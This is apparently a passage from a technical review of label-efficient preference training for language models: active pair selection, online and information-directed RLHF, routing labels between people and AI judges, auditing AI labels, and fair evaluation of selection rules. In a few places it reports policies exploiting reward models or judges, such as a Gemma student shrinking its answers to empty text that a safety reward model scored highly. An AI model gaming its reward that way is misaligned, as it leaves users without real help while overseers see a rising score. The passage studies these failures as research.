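In the simplest cycle, the policy generates two responses to each prompt and sends both to the judge. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this passive exploration, because the policy tries something new only by chance, and argues that it explores too little even with many samples. If the policy writes a certain useful kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, two responses to each of 1,000 prompts will include it about twice. With 16 responses per prompt, it will appear about 16 times, and a selection rule can then choose it for a person to judge.

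Generating more candidate responses brings diminishing returns in the reward gap between the best and the worst. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from one with two responses to 120 with 16 and 4,950 with 100. But if the rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected gap grows more slowly, from 1.1 standard deviations with two responses to 3.5 with 16 and 5.0 with 100. Going from two to 16 responses triples the gap, while going from 16 to 100 widens it by about 40% and requires generating more than six times as many responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 100 candidates, and Asghari and colleagues used 16.

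The candidates also have to differ from one another. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) generated 25 responses per prompt and paired the one a reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. It used a temperature of 0.1, at which the policy nearly always picks the most probable next token, so many of the 25 were probably close to identical. To save computation, it generated all the responses once, from the initial policy, instead of generating new ones as the policy changed.

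Similar responses waste labels too, because the judge often can't choose between them. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) deals with this by comparing candidates for a prompt one after another and stopping at the first comparison that isn't a tie. If half of all comparisons are ties, this takes two comparisons per prompt on average. However, the winner has beaten only one other candidate, so it may be far from the best.

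Another approach leaves the choice of pairs alone and makes the policy itself more adventurous. The method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* adds a term to the reward model's loss:

loss = (misfit to the labels) − α · (the best result any policy could achieve under this reward model)

The second term favours reward models that predict higher rewards. If the existing labels are equally consistent with a reward of 0 or 2 for an unfamiliar style of answer, the term raises the estimate towards 2, and the policy begins to write in that style. Labels on the new answers then confirm or correct the estimate. The number α sets how strongly the method favours higher estimates.

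### How often to update the reward model and the policy

Refitting the reward model to all the labels after every round takes a lot of computation when there are many rounds. Over 313 rounds of 64 labels, the program would process labels more than 3 million times, about 157 times as many as if it used each label once. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) avoids this by updating the reward model from the new labels alone. Its method records how sharply the earlier losses curved and uses this to make smaller updates in directions that earlier labels have already determined well. In one experiment, the method selected 6,400 examples from an existing preference dataset. In another, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote new responses during training, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model judged them.

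PPO can also perform poorly when the reward model keeps changing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studied this with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy on Reddit summaries. Its method retrains the reward model without collecting new labels, by giving more weight to existing labels on responses like those the policy now writes. Retraining after every 10,000 policy samples gave significantly worse final results than waiting longer, probably because PPO's value function has to adapt to each new reward model. The value function's errors were high for roughly the first 20,000 samples. For a short training run, frequent retraining may still be better, since it gave better results early on.

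Asghari and colleagues update the policy after every 64 labels, far more often than this result would support. But they use a variation of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not need a value function, so they avoid that particular delay.

### When to stop

A team has to decide when to pause policy training within a round and when to stop buying labels. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* describes a rule for the first decision. The team trains the policy against a reward model that stands in for expert judgement until the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors, then stops, collects fresh judgements from experts and updates the reward model.

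The obvious signal to stop running more rounds is that performance has stopped improving. In the Reddit experiment with reweighted labels, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.7%. Two rounds of the new method gave 68.6%, three gave 71.7%, four gave 74.4% and five gave 74.9%. The gains appear to have run out by the fifth round, although this was a single run with a reward model as the judge.

Human judges would need to make about 60,000 comparisons for each of the two policies to tell 74.9% from 74.4% with reasonable confidence. With 400 comparisons each, they could detect only a difference of about six points or more. A single round will rarely show a clear gain, so a team should compare the current policy with the one from several rounds earlier.

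The team can also use the reward models to judge when selection has stopped being useful. If an ensemble disagrees no more about the pairs the rule selects than about pairs drawn at random, the team can switch to random pairs or spend the money on something else.

### Offline, periodic, online and information-directed training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, compares four versions of the cycle on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. In all four, the reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulates human labellers.

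Offline RLHF collects all its labels before training. Periodic RLHF alternates between collecting a batch of labels and retraining, so later labels are for responses from a better policy. Online RLHF updates the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels, and randomly chooses two of the 16 responses to each prompt for labelling. The fourth version, information-directed exploration, runs on the same schedule but chooses the pair for which the reward model's prediction is most uncertain. None of the versions selects prompts, and Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection for future work.

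### One step of the information-directed version

A step starts with 64 prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each, which makes 1,024 responses and 120 possible pairs per prompt. The reward model is an epistemic neural network with one main head and 100 extra ones. To get the reward under extra head number 37, for example, the program adds three numbers:

reward = main head's score + score from fixed random network 37 + score from trainable network 37

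For each pair, the program turns the rewards into 100 predicted probabilities that the first response wins and calculates their variance. Following the InfoMax rule, it sends each prompt's highest-variance pair to the simulator, which returns 64 labels.

The program first trains the reward model, using the labels to update the main head and then the 100 trainable networks. The random networks never change. While the program updates the trainable networks, it freezes the underlying language model so that the extra heads can't change what the main head relies on. The extra heads enlarge the model by well under 5%.

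The program then updates the policy twice. For each of the 64 prompts, the first update uses the labelled pair and a pair made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses under the new reward model. The second update uses 64 new prompts with 16 responses each, and pairs the best response with the worst and the second best with the second worst. Both updates use every pair in both orders, so 64 labels lead to 512 ordered pairs. The program generates 32 responses for every label it obtains. A label affects the policy only through the reward model, so the policy can also learn from prompts that nobody has judged.

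### The small constant that prevents collapse

Online training of this kind often improves a policy for a while and then makes it much worse. Asghari and colleagues call this "tanking". They prevent it by adding a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal the policy receives.

Suppose, for example, that the signal is the predicted chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives response A a 70% chance against B, A's signal is +0.2 and B's is −0.2, so training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B with equal force. Adding a nudge of 0.05 changes the signals to +0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the policy more strongly towards A than away from B. When the prediction is 50%, both responses receive a slight upward push instead of none.

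A slight bias towards raising probabilities may help because it keeps the policy closer to text it already writes. In DPO, the probability that responses lose during training can go to text that resembles neither response in the pair.

That explanation is incomplete, because a constant should make no difference on average if the responses are random draws from the current policy. Frequent responses receive more nudges than rare ones, but each nudge changes the probabilities less, so the effects cancel. The nudge's effect must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal. For instance, the batches are small, and many pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which are not random draws.

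### How much of the saving comes from selection

The information-directed version matched offline RLHF with a tenth of the labels, measured by win rate against the policy from before preference training. In one of the sample questions Asghari and colleagues give, the policies had to work out how far a man walked, given that he would have gone 20 kilometres further at 14 kilometres an hour instead of 10. The offline policy answered 33.33, which was not among the options, and the information-directed policy correctly answered 50. They chose such examples because they were simple and extreme, so the examples show the kind of improvement but not its size.

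The tenfold saving combines two savings, which multiply:

total saving = (offline labels ÷ online labels) × (online labels ÷ information-directed labels)

Each term counts the labels needed to reach the same win rate. The first is the benefit of updating online, and the second is the benefit of choosing pairs by variance. For example, if online RLHF with random pairs needed 60,000 labels, online updating would account for a factor of 3.3 and selection for a factor of 3.

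The paper's learning curves show that both parts matter. The periodic and online versions did much better than offline training, and the information-directed version did better again. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also concludes that the two simpler versions help but don't match the information-directed one. Some of the tenfold saving would therefore remain if the team picked its pairs at random.

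Even the comparison with online RLHF doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of selection. The other versions use a reward model whose final layer is a simple weighted sum. In the information-directed version, Asghari and colleagues replaced that layer with a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A better reward model could produce part of the second factor regardless of which pairs were chosen. Running the new reward model with random pairs would show whether it does.

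Computing also adds to the cost. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that online methods tend to use more computing than offline ones, because they generate responses and train an extra reward model, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. At 32 responses per label, 20,000 labels require 640,000 responses. Saving 180,000 human labels at a dollar or more each would probably pay for the extra computing, but saving as many labels from an AI judge at less than a cent each might not.

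### The projected thousandfold saving

The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues expect at one million labels means that offline RLHF would need one billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the same form to each method's win rate *w* after *n* labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

When *n* = *a*, the win rate is 50%, so the policy performs as well as its starting point. The exponent *b* sets how fast the share of losses then shrinks. Each time the number of labels doubles, the remaining losses fall by about 7% if *b* is 0.1 and about 13% if *b* is 0.2.

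Write a₁ and b₁ for the information-directed version and a₀ and b₀ for offline RLHF. If offline RLHF needs *m* labels to match the other method's win rate at *n*, the two shares of losses are equal, so (m/a₀)^b₀ = (n/a₁)^b₁. Solving for *m* and dividing by *n* gives

saving = m/n = (a₀/n) · (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₀)

The saving is therefore proportional to *n*^(b₁/b₀ − 1). As the team buys more labels, the saving stays constant if the two exponents are equal and grows without limit if b₁ is larger.

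The projection requires a ratio of about 2.2, because the reported saving grows by a factor of 100, from 10 to 1,000, while *n* grows by a factor of 50, from 20,000 to one million labels. The projected saving is very sensitive to this ratio. The table starts from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels in every case.

| Ratio of the exponents, b₁/b₀ | Saving at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
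| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 | about 3,500 |

The experiment used about 200,000 labels. The projection extends the offline RLHF curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many, and the other curve to one million, five times as many. An error in either exponent too small to notice within the experiment could change the projected saving several times over. Nobody is likely to check the offline end of the projection with people, since a billion human labels would cost at least a billion dollars.

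The form of the curve is also an assumption. Both win rates approach 100% on this curve, so offline RLHF eventually catches up. If offline training levelled off at 80%, for example, no number of labels would match a policy that won 85% of the time, and the saving would be undefined. If both methods levelled off at the same win rate, the saving at that level would be little help in choosing between them.

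The simulator also limits these results. The Weekly Salt notes that the study relies on a single simulator-based evaluation with no new human labels, and considers the saving measured in the simulator more solid than the projection. Unlike real annotators, the simulator returns labels instantly, and its labels aren't affected by fatigue or a changing interpretation of the instructions. A policy could also gain by learning the simulator's peculiarities, and it can learn more of them as it receives more labels.

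Other teams can't easily test the method with human annotators, because the paper withholds details needed to reproduce it. A team that builds its own version should compare it with online training that uses random pairs and the same reward model, especially since other experiments from 2026 found much less benefit from selection.

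## Dividing the labels between people and AI judges

At the prices Lambert gives, a human label costs at least a hundred times as much as one from an AI judge. A team with 10,000 pairs and money for 600 human labels can have an AI judge label the other 9,400. Every pair then gets a label, so a pair is worth showing to a person only if the AI label would have been wrong. The selection rules described earlier are instead meant to find the pairs whose labels would teach the model most.

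### Routing each pair to a person or an AI judge

A router is a model that decides whether a person or the AI judge labels each pair of outputs. To train one, the team has both people and the AI judge label a sample of pairs, and the router learns which kinds of pair the AI judge gets wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) uses a router to combine human labels on some pairs with AI labels on the rest.

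A router should send people the kinds of examples on which the judge disagrees with people more often than people disagree with each other. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 30% of pairs about medicine and 30% of pairs of poems, while two people disagree with each other on 10% of the medical pairs and 30% of the poems. The human labels should go to medicine, because another person's opinion on the poems is no more reliable than the judge's.

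*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router for checking product data against written rules in online retail. It accepts an AI model's immediate answer for easy items, has the model reason at length where that is likely to help, and sends people the items on which both methods are unreliable. The paper treats human review as correct but acknowledges that reviewers can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules.

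A team can also estimate the judge's errors without training a router, by comparing the judge with other models. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had a 4-billion-parameter model predict which of two responses a person with a given profile would prefer. Three other language models made the same prediction. If the small model gives the first response a probability *p*, and the other models give it *m* on average, then

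expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

If the small model predicts 50%, its expected error is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. If it predicts 90% and the others average 30%, its expected error is 0.57. The rule therefore sends people the examples where the small model is confident but the other models contradict it, which a rule based on the small model's own uncertainty would skip.

Ding and colleagues used the rule to choose 20% of the comparisons to receive true labels, and labelled the rest with the small model's predictions. They then trained the small model on all the comparisons with DPO. This closed 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone, compared with 50 to 59% for a rival rule and 40 to 49% for choosing by the model's own uncertainty. The gap was small, however, and the new rule beat the rival by only about half a point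 or less on a 100-point measure of how well the small model predicted preferences. The "true" labels were also synthetic, although 13 people who ranked the small models' answers without knowing their source preferred the new method to choosing by uncertainty.

The formula above weights all errors equally, so it can leave some people's preferences badly represented. Ding and colleagues add weights for groups that the developers want to serve well and for people whose labels are currently least accurate. But when a chosen tenth of the profiles counted double, with no extra weight for those with the least accurate labels, that tenth received over a third of the true labels, and the worst-represented profiles did worse.

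### Correcting the labels an AI judge probably got wrong

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to label every example and a reward model to find the judge's mistakes.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and the criteria for a good response.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels and calculates each pair's reward gap, meaning the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other. A negative gap means that the reward model contradicts a label from its own training data.
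3. The program sorts the pairs by gap and finds where the curve bends sharply. If the confident region begins at a gap of 3, it reverses all labels with gaps below −3 without asking anyone. People start labelling from that point.
4. The program trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. It leaves out many of the uncertain ones, and then returns to step 2.

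Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Because only a quarter of the data was used for training, the 6% amounts to 24% of the training pairs, about the share that GPT-4o got wrong.

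Giving people the same number of random pairs helped far less, because about three in four of their labels confirmed GPT-4o's. Xu and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times that of random correction on Anthropic's data and 5.3 times on the summaries. Both comparisons use equal numbers of labels, so the figures don't measure how many labels the method saves.

The corrections helped little without the repetition and the removal of uncertain AI labels in step 4. In a run that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds with both raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels but neither measure, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

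Targeted human corrections also helped a small student model. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's data with four different sets of labels, and measured each version's win rate against the fine-tuned model it started from. The win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 52.5% with random human corrections, 55.7% with human labels throughout and 58.1% with targeted human corrections.

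However, Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels in this experiment. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's and 20% of the summaries. They did this to remove labelling mistakes, and DPO did work better on the altered labels. But the reversals also brought the labels closer to what a reward model can learn and removed many of the disagreements that would make a real labelling project harder, so a team working with new human labels should not expect to need only 6%.

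### Training a cheaper judge on a few expert labels

A team can also use its expert labels to train a judge, instead of correcting an existing judge's labels. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student. The student wrote four responses to each of 16,800 prompts. The expert, which was GPT rather than a person, scored about 1,700 responses from 0 to 5 and justified each score in writing. A second copy of Llama 2 learned to write such evaluations and scored the remaining responses. DPO then trained the student on the best and worst response to each prompt.

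The expert scored the student's own responses because they varied in quality. Most of the 3,000 existing example answers were good, so a balanced training set could include only 200 of them.

With 1,700 expert scores, the student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 1.2 to 1.3 points from 3.15%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points from 43.1%. Building DPO pairs directly from the expert scores, without training a judge, gained less than 0.1 points. Increasing the budget to 4,800 scores made the judge more accurate but reduced the AlpacaEval gain to between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that a noisier judge keeps the student from fitting the judge's preferences too closely. The drop is small enough that it could also be due to chance. Choosing responses for variety instead of at random usually added less than half a point.

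*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real annotators. It uses human labels both to find a reward model's weaknesses and to guide AI judges. When the reward model misranks a human-labelled pair, the program retrieves eight similar pairs from a large unchecked pool. When the reward model ranks the pair correctly with 90% confidence, the program retrieves only one. AI judges then label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their instructions.

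In a test of one round, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when AI judges alone filtered the new data and by 2.3 points when people did. In a separate test, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they followed a detailed protocol and used search engines, code execution and AI assistants. A few hundred careful labels may therefore improve a reward model more than several times as many quick ones.

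### Why savings in classification may not carry over

The largest published reductions in training data come from classification, where each item has a label such as "clickbait" or "not clickbait". *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method that Google uses to detect unsafe advertisements. A language model labels a large set of ads, and a program groups similar ads within each label. Where a "clickbait" group overlaps a "not clickbait" group, the program picks the most similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. Some of the expert labels are then used to train the next version of the model, and the rest are used to test it.

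They measure success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who each call 5% of ads clickbait would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

The table compares models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels. The values are each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa. The experts' agreement with each other was about 0.8.

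| Model and task | Crowdsourced labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model matched its earlier performance with far fewer labels but barely improved on it. The experiment doesn't show how much the selection of examples contributed, because experts also replaced the crowd as labellers. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Separating the two effects would require comparison with a model trained on the same number of expert labels for randomly chosen examples. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no results.

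Two features of this task make large savings more likely than in preference labelling. First, fewer than 1% of the ads are clickbait, so 1,000 random ads would include fewer than ten clickbait examples, while the selected sets were about 40% positive. Preference pairs have no such rare class, since every pair contains a winner and a loser. Second, experts can apply a written policy consistently. Krause and Chang needed a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced labels reliably. In OpenAI's summarization project, people agreed on 73 to 77% of comparisons, which is a kappa of about 0.5 if each response is equally likely to win. When agreement is this low, labels near the boundary are the noisiest.

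### Errors that confidence does not reveal

All these methods can miss an error that the AI judge shares with the model that wrote the answer. Suppose a large model recommends an outdated drug dose, and the judge learned the same dose from similar training text. The judge confidently prefers that answer to one with the correct dose. If it does so consistently, a reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference and gives the pair a large positive reward gap. The method of Xu and colleagues then classifies the label as needing no correction.

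Comparing several models helps only if some of them get the dose right. If the small model and the three others all give the outdated answer a 90% chance of winning, the expected error is 0.09, and the pair is unlikely to be sent to a person. A learned router can catch the error only if its training sample contained enough similar errors. Liu and colleagues face this problem on a far larger scale, because their second stage filters tens of millions of pairs without human checks. It keeps a pair's existing label whenever the reward model gives that label more than a 50% chance of being right.

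A more cautious arrangement uses AI judges only to decide how many people should see each pair. *CropReward* (2026) does this for almost 107,000 comparisons of cropped photographs. The number of annotators depends on how much five AI judges agree, but people supply every final label and don't see the AI votes. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) supports this approach. It found that, in text and audio, people agreed with one another more on responses that AI ratings clearly separated. But people who agree with one another may still disagree with the AI, so at least one person has to look at each pair.

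### Auditing the pairs that people never see

A random audit can find shared errors because it selects pairs regardless of the judge's confidence. The team draws pairs at random from those the router did not send to people, mixes them with the other pairs awaiting labels, and hides the AI label. Annotators need time and sources to check facts, or they may accept the same plausible mistakes as the judge.

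Suppose the team audits 200 of its 9,400 AI-labelled pairs, and each has a clear right answer. The chance of finding at least one wrong label is 1 − (1 − e)²⁰⁰, where *e* is the share of wrong labels.

| Share of AI labels that are wrong | Wrong labels among 9,400 | Expected in the audit | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 47 | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 94 | 2 | 87% |
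| 1.5% | 141 | 3 | 95% |
| 5% | 470 | 10 | over 99.9% |

If the team finds no errors in the audit, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the labels are wrong, which could still mean about 140 wrong labels. If it finds ten, the true share is probably between 2.4% and 9%. Xu and colleagues also had people check some high-confidence labels, but fewer than 0.1% of them. On the quarter of Anthropic's data, that is at most 40 pairs, so even if people agreed with every label they checked, as many as 7% of the labels could be wrong. The check is still large enough for its purpose, which was to catch a judge that had badly misunderstood the task.

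Open-ended preferences are harder to audit, because people will disagree with some of a judge's labels even when it is as good as a person. If two people normally disagree on 25% of pairs, such a judge would also disagree with an annotator on about 25%, and in a sample of 200, chance alone could put the measured rate anywhere from 19% to 31%. Ten extra errors, which would be obvious in a classification task, could go unnoticed. Having three people judge each pair makes serious errors clearer. All three will reject the AI label only 1.6% of the time if 75% of people would side with it, but 42% of the time if 75% would side against it.

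A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in one subject. Suppose 2% of the AI-labelled pairs concern drug doses, and the judge is wrong on half of them. The audit would include about four such pairs, two of them wrongly labelled, which is too few to show that the judge does badly on doses. A further 50 pairs drawn only from questions about doses would contain about 25 errors. The team should therefore run a separate audit for each subject where mistakes are harmful, and have people label every pair on any subject that fails its audit.

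## Testing whether selection saves labels

Choosing pairs takes computing and engineering work, so a selection rule has to do better than drawing the same number of pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues report that their rules matched or beat random selection with one-sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain from selection, and selection made each training cycle take 20 times as long. The two teams worked under very different conditions, so both results may be correct.

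### What a fair test requires

The selection rule and the random baseline should draw from the same prompts and candidate responses. Both should use the same number of labels from the same judge, and train the same student for the same number of steps. If the rule chose among responses by 30 models while the baseline used only the student's own, any gain could come from the better responses rather than from the rule.

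The selection rule and the random baseline also need equal tuning. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) compared the random baselines that different papers had reported on two standard image-classification datasets. With ordinary training, its own random baselines were more accurate than the others, so a rule that beat a published baseline might have lost to a well-trained one. Tuning only the rule favours it even if the settings make no difference, because the best of 12 equally good runs scores about 1.6 standard deviations above their average by chance.

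The result of a single run also depends on chance, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) allowed for this by drawing five starting sets of labelled images and training five models from each, or 25 for each selection method. Across these runs, no method differed significantly from random selection. The number of runs a team needs depends on how much scores vary between runs. If their standard deviation is 0.006, three runs of each method will detect a true difference of about 0.018 four times in five, and five runs will detect a difference of about 0.012 equally often.

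The selection rule, the data split and the student's starting weights should each have their own random seed. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) notes that with one shared seed, a single extra random draw by the selection rule can change the model's starting weights. The test would then compare students with different starting weights as well as different sets of pairs.

Comparing selection rules at one label budget can mislead, since a rule that leads at 500 labels may trail at 5,000. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) reports a very large grid of experiments designed to find out why published results contradict one another. It recommends summarising a run only by the average over its whole learning curve, and repeating the comparison under several combinations of settings drawn from a wide range. It also found large differences between authors' implementations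 of the same rule.

The final comparison needs a judge that supplied none of the training labels, because a judge will rate a student highly if the student has learned to exploit it. The comparison also needs tests with checkable answers, which can reveal a loss of ability that preference judges miss.

### Selecting among 30 models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters judged the responses, scoring them from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Each selection rule picked one pair of responses per prompt, and the response with the higher average score counted as the preferred one. Melikidze and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with DPO on each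 rule's pairs, and separately trained a reward model on the same pairs.

They tested the students on school mathematics, instructions that a program can check, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model ranks responses. The table shows gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair.

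| Method | Student: mean of four tests | Student: mean without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model | Score gap in the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.278 | 1.0 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.5 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.224 | 0.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 0.2 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.339 | 2.6 |
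| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every response | 0.111 | 0.052 | 0.318 | 3.3 |
| Fixed pair: Qwen 32B preferred to Qwen 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.077 | 0.100 | 1.6 |

The student did worse with the three older rules than with random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best response and found it, but they usually paired it with another excellent one. InfoMax often chose responses by small, older models, whose erratic quality made their rewards hard to predict.

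*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response, and that wider gaps between chosen and rejected responses help largely because they improve the chosen one. The results here fit that explanation poorly. Chosen responses scored 4.86 on average under double Thompson sampling and 4.75 under DRTS, yet the student gained less than a fifth as much under double Thompson sampling. The main difference was in the rejected responses, which scored 4.58 under double Thompson sampling and 1.97 under DRTS.

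AlpacaEval 2 contributes much of the average because its scores rose far more than those of the other tests. Without it, DRTS's lead over random selection falls from 0.081 to 0.047, which is still clear and comes mostly from TruthfulQA.

The fixed Qwen pairing produced the best student and needed no labels. This suggests that labels were unnecessary for training this student with DPO on common kinds of prompt, however the pairs were chosen. But the same pairing produced a much worse reward model than random selection did. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models.

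Over five seeds, the student's mean gain was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, somewhat below the headline figures. Melikidze and colleagues had tried 12 combinations of settings for the uncertainty model under each active rule and kept the one with the best final results, which may explain much of the drop. Random selection has no such settings to tune. The remaining lead over random selection is many times the standard deviation of 0.006, so chance can't explain it. DRTS and DeltaUCB also beat random selection on three other collections of prompts, with gains of 0.088 to 0.114 compared with 0.033 to 0.052.

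The evidence that selection improves reward models is weaker. The five-seed averages were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random selection. The best settings for reward models differed from those for DPO, which may partly explain why these averages are lower than the headline figures.

### The claim of one-sixth of the labels

Students trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than students trained on 60,000 random pairs. The figure of one-sixth comes from the upper end of that range and applies only to DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, which reduces the number of labels by a factor of 1.5.

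Even for DPO the saving may be smaller, because the random curve ended at 60,000 pairs but may have levelled off earlier. If random selection had already reached its final score with 20,000 pairs, the saving at that score would be a factor of two to four. The saving can't be calculated at the higher scores that DRTS reached, because random selection never reached them.

The count also leaves out the many preference labels used earlier to train the reward model. The uncertainty estimates came from 20 small heads on top of that model, a frozen 4-billion-parameter one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. A team working on a subject the reward model doesn't cover would start with worse estimates. In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, Melikidze and colleagues claim the saving only for "some settings", and say the method reduces costs when feedback is the main bottleneck.

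Generating the pool of roughly 1.8 million responses took about 600 GPU-hours. Scoring every response took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. A team using the method in practice would judge only the selected pairs, but it would still have to generate 30 responses to every prompt. A pool of ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, would need only a third as many responses, and it gave DRTS a gain of 0.090, compared with 0.112 for all 30 models.

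### Selecting among the student's own responses

Oh and colleagues studied online DPO, in which the student writes all the candidates in batches and learns from the labels on each batch before writing the next. The students were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each experiment used 10,000 examples from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data or UltraFeedback. The researchers based their selection rule on Muldrew and colleagues' rule, choosing prompts by entropy and then pairs by the largest implicit reward gap. They compared it with random selection under the same label and training budgets, running each method with three seeds.

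The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and easily exploited reward model, to GPT-5. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and student, and active selection in the other 10. Many of these differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. With judges from the GPT-5 family, however, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. The largest difference was on harmlessness, where Qwen3-1.7B's win rate rose to 85% with random selection, compared with 66% with active selection.

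The same judge labelled the pairs and measured the win rate, so the win rate was not an independent check. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which revealed failures that the win rate had hidden. When Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, its answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. Beaver probably scored empty answers higher because they can't be harmful.

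Active selection was better than random selection at avoiding such collapses with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random selection, the model's average accuracy fell by 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points under Beaver and fell by 0.4 under DeBERTa. The standard deviation for random selection under Beaver was 15.9 points, about what would result if accuracy barely changed in two runs and fell by 28 points in a third.

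One collapse in three runs is too little evidence to judge a method. Over all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random selection and three with active selection, so active selection may make collapse less likely but doesn't prevent it. The three active-selection cases were all on UltraFeedback, and two of them involved Skywork, one of the stronger judges.

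A cycle of selection and training took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long, because the program had to generate and score extra candidates. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection is hard to justify as a default. They tested only one rule for it, on students with up to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't rule out a gain with DRTS, rules that seek variety, or much larger students.

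### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in at least four ways, and neither team varied all of them separately.

| Difference | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | 30 models | The student | Partial: DRTS on smaller pools, without random selection on each |
| Selection rule | Five active rules, including DRTS and DeltaUCB | Entropy, then largest implicit gap | Good for the five rules on one pool; none for the entropy-and-gap rule |
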